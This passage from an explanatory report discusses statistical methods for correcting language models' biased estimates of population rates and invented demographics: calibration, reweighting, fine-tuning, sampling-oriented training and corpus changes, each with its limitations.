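Suppose a is 0 and b is 2. The model then doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds. A true rate of 30% has odds of 3/7, which the model turns into 9/49, so it estimates 9/58, or 15.5%. Taking the square root of 9/49 corrects this, giving odds of 3/7 and a rate of 30%.

The correction becomes unreliable when b is small. If b is 0.1, dividing by it makes any random error in the model's log-odds ten times as large. The correction fails completely for a model that gives the same answer every time. If every invented engineer is a man, the sample looks the same whether the model would estimate women's real share at 5% or 40%.

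Kambhatla and colleagues avoided the division by predicting people's shares directly from the model's. They fitted each correction on most of a survey's questions and tested it on others from the same survey. These are the averages for their five main models:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, asked five times | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Single answer, five different wordings | 64.1 | 84.6 |
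| Probability for every answer | 80.1 | 85.1 |

Between 1 and 10 examples were often enough to get most of the benefit, but the correction may be learning what survey answers look like in general and making little use of the model's own answers. On the survey of values, 9 of the 15 combinations of model and method ended with exactly the same score, 80.3, although their starting scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The same thing would happen if the correction replaced each model's answers with one fixed guess. A fair test would include such a guess as a baseline, as Plečko and colleagues did when they compared models with the overall average.

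The correction also made results worse for some groups. The average score rose from 70 to 81 for Central Africa but fell from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand, where the models had already done well.

### Why a correction may not transfer

A correction fitted to known rates works only to the extent that the model's errors on new rates resemble its errors on the known ones. Suppose we fit a slope of 2 on diseases and then apply the correction to crimes, where the model's estimates are already right. The correction would change an accurate estimate of 15.5% to 30%.

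Reporting bias is especially hard to correct this way because the distortion differs from one thing to the next. In the invented country, a model that followed the text would put cause B at 68% of deaths and cause A at 30%, when the true shares are 5% and 90%. The correction above can reduce exaggeration and a general tendency to guess high, but as long as b is positive, it always turns a higher estimate into a higher rate, so B would still come out above A.

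The right correction can differ even within one dataset. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) includes a program that guesses where Reddit users live and gives each guess a confidence score. The researchers fitted a curve that converts this score into the observed chance of being right. When the program guessed whether someone lived in the United States, the curve cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9 percentage points to about 1. But users who mention their location need a different curve from those who don't. The researchers knew the locations only of people who had disclosed them, so they imitated the other users by hiding those mentions. The program guessed the right state about 77% of the time when the mentions were visible and 52% when they were hidden.

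More accurate predictions about individuals don't guarantee more accurate statistics about groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) recalibrated a method that predicts American voters' race from their surnames and neighborhoods. Adding Gemini's guesses raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. Yet every recalibrated version gave more biased estimates of racial gaps in registration and age than the original method.

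### Reweighting invented people

If a model invents too many of one group, a researcher can count those people less. The weight for each person is

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

In the audit of occupations, 78% of the engineers Gemini invented were women, compared with 15% of real engineers. Reweighting would give each invented woman a weight of 0.15 / 0.78, or 0.19, and each invented man a weight of 0.85 / 0.22, or 3.9. The weighted sample would then have the right share of women, but the men, who make up 22% of the sample, would carry 85% of the weight. Averages from 1,000 such engineers would be only about as precise as averages from 300 with equal weights.

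Reweighting can't restore a group that is missing from the sample. In the typical occupation, all the workers that DeepSeek and Mistral generated had the same gender, so there was no one of the other gender to weight more heavily. Reweighting also doesn't change any person's details. If a model generates male and female engineers who are paid the same, the weighted sample will still have no pay gap among engineers.

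To match several characteristics at once, researchers often use *iterative proportional fitting*. They adjust the weights until the age totals are right, then adjust them for income, which disturbs the ages slightly, and repeat both steps until the weights stop changing. This corrects each total but not how the characteristics are combined. If a model makes every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, reweighting cannot produce a male nurse. Getting one set of totals right also may not correct others. *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (2026) found that matching how people spend their time did not by itself make a sample of phone users more representative in age and income.

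*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) suggests such weights for simulated populations and also fits a straight line to convert the model's probabilities to observed figures. But if the population totals are known in advance, it is simpler to have an ordinary program choose each person's age, sex and job from official tables and ask the model to write only the rest. This avoids extreme weights and missing groups, though the model can still get the details it adds wrong.

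### Fine-tuning on real populations

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen text. Plečko and colleagues used it to test whether models can learn population statistics from descriptions of individuals. They drew 2,500 people from a national survey on drug use and 2,500 from one on health, and had another model write a short story about each person. Every story had to mention all the listed facts, including that someone had never used heroin or didn't have asthma, so the stories had almost no reporting bias.

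Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, still learned little from them. On the simpler tasks about drug use, Llama's stated estimates improved in 6 cases out of 10 and Mistral's in 3. The results for health were mixed, and Mistral's estimates got worse more often than they improved. On the harder tasks, stated estimates never improved for either survey.

This result suggests that unbiased text is not enough, but the test was small. The 2,500 people were spread over 50 states, or about 50 per state. If 12% of a state's residents have diabetes, the rate in a sample of 50 will typically be off by four or five percentage points, so even a perfect learner would have made errors. The format also differed between training and testing, since the model was trained on stories and tested with multiple-choice questions.

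Training a model directly on the share of people who give each answer seems to work better. Chen and colleagues, who found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate political differences, describe earlier work in which such training improved predictions of whole countries' answers but generalized poorly. Plečko and colleagues avoided it because it teaches a model facts from a table instead of how to learn rates from cases. For someone who only needs those facts, looking them up in the table takes less work than training a model, and the table is easier to keep current.

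### Teaching a model to sample

How developers score a model's answers in training affects whether it learns to vary them. Suppose 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, and training rewards the model whenever its answer matches a randomly chosen person's. Always answering A earns the reward 70% of the time, while answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns it only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so this training teaches the model to always answer A.

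A different penalty teaches the model to match the shares:

penalty = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the share of people who give answer x and q(x) is the model's probability for it. The penalty is lowest when q equals p for every answer. Ordinary pretraining uses the same principle, which is why a base model tends to match the proportions in its text.

Developers could also ask a model for a distribution such as "70% A and 30% B", have it generate 100 answers, and reward the whole set for matching that distribution. This training would address the failure that Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, which could describe a distribution but not sample from it. It wouldn't correct a false belief. If a model wrongly thought that cause B accounts for 68% of deaths, it would still attribute 68 of every 100 deaths it invented to B.

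When a user already has the right shares, a random number generator can choose the answers without any special training.

### Changing the pretraining text

Correcting the pretraining text would deal with reporting bias at its source, but adding more text of the same kind won't help, because other collections tend to have the same distortions and gaps.

Developers could remove some of the articles about overreported subjects from the training data. To get the proportions right, they would need to know how often each kind of event is reported, which changes over time. Deleting articles about murder would also remove much of the training data's information about it. Adding official tables and survey records seems less harmful, but these cover only what somebody has counted. A model trained on them might also give the right murder rate when asked and still put too many murders in the stories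 it writes.

Asking people to write down what they normally leave out can work, as it did with photograph captions. Doing this for a whole corpus would be very expensive, but it may be practical for a subject where errors matter most.

Later training could undo the benefit of correcting the corpus, so a developer would still have to check the finished assistant. Among the workers OLMo 7B invented, the share of women was lower than in the corpus before post-training and higher afterward.

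### Which method fits which use?

| What the user needs | Method to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A published rate | Query an official database | Whether the figure is for the right group, place and year |
| An unpublished rate | Combine the model's estimate with a small real sample | Whether the model is overconfident |
| Many similar rates, some of them known | Fit a correction on some known rates and test it on the rest | Whether it beats giving the average every time |
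| A realistic set of invented people | Choose their main characteristics from official tables | Whether the details the model adds are realistic |
| The meaning of a test result | Supply the base rate and the test's accuracy, and ask for the steps | Whether the base rate is for people like the patient |
| A forecast | Ask how often similar events have happened, then for a probability | Its record on unrelated past questions |

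Fine-tuning makes the most sense for an organization that needs a very large number of simulated answers and has enough real answers to test them against. For something nobody has counted, such as how often people drop glasses, a user can only ask the model for a rate and treat the answer as a guess.
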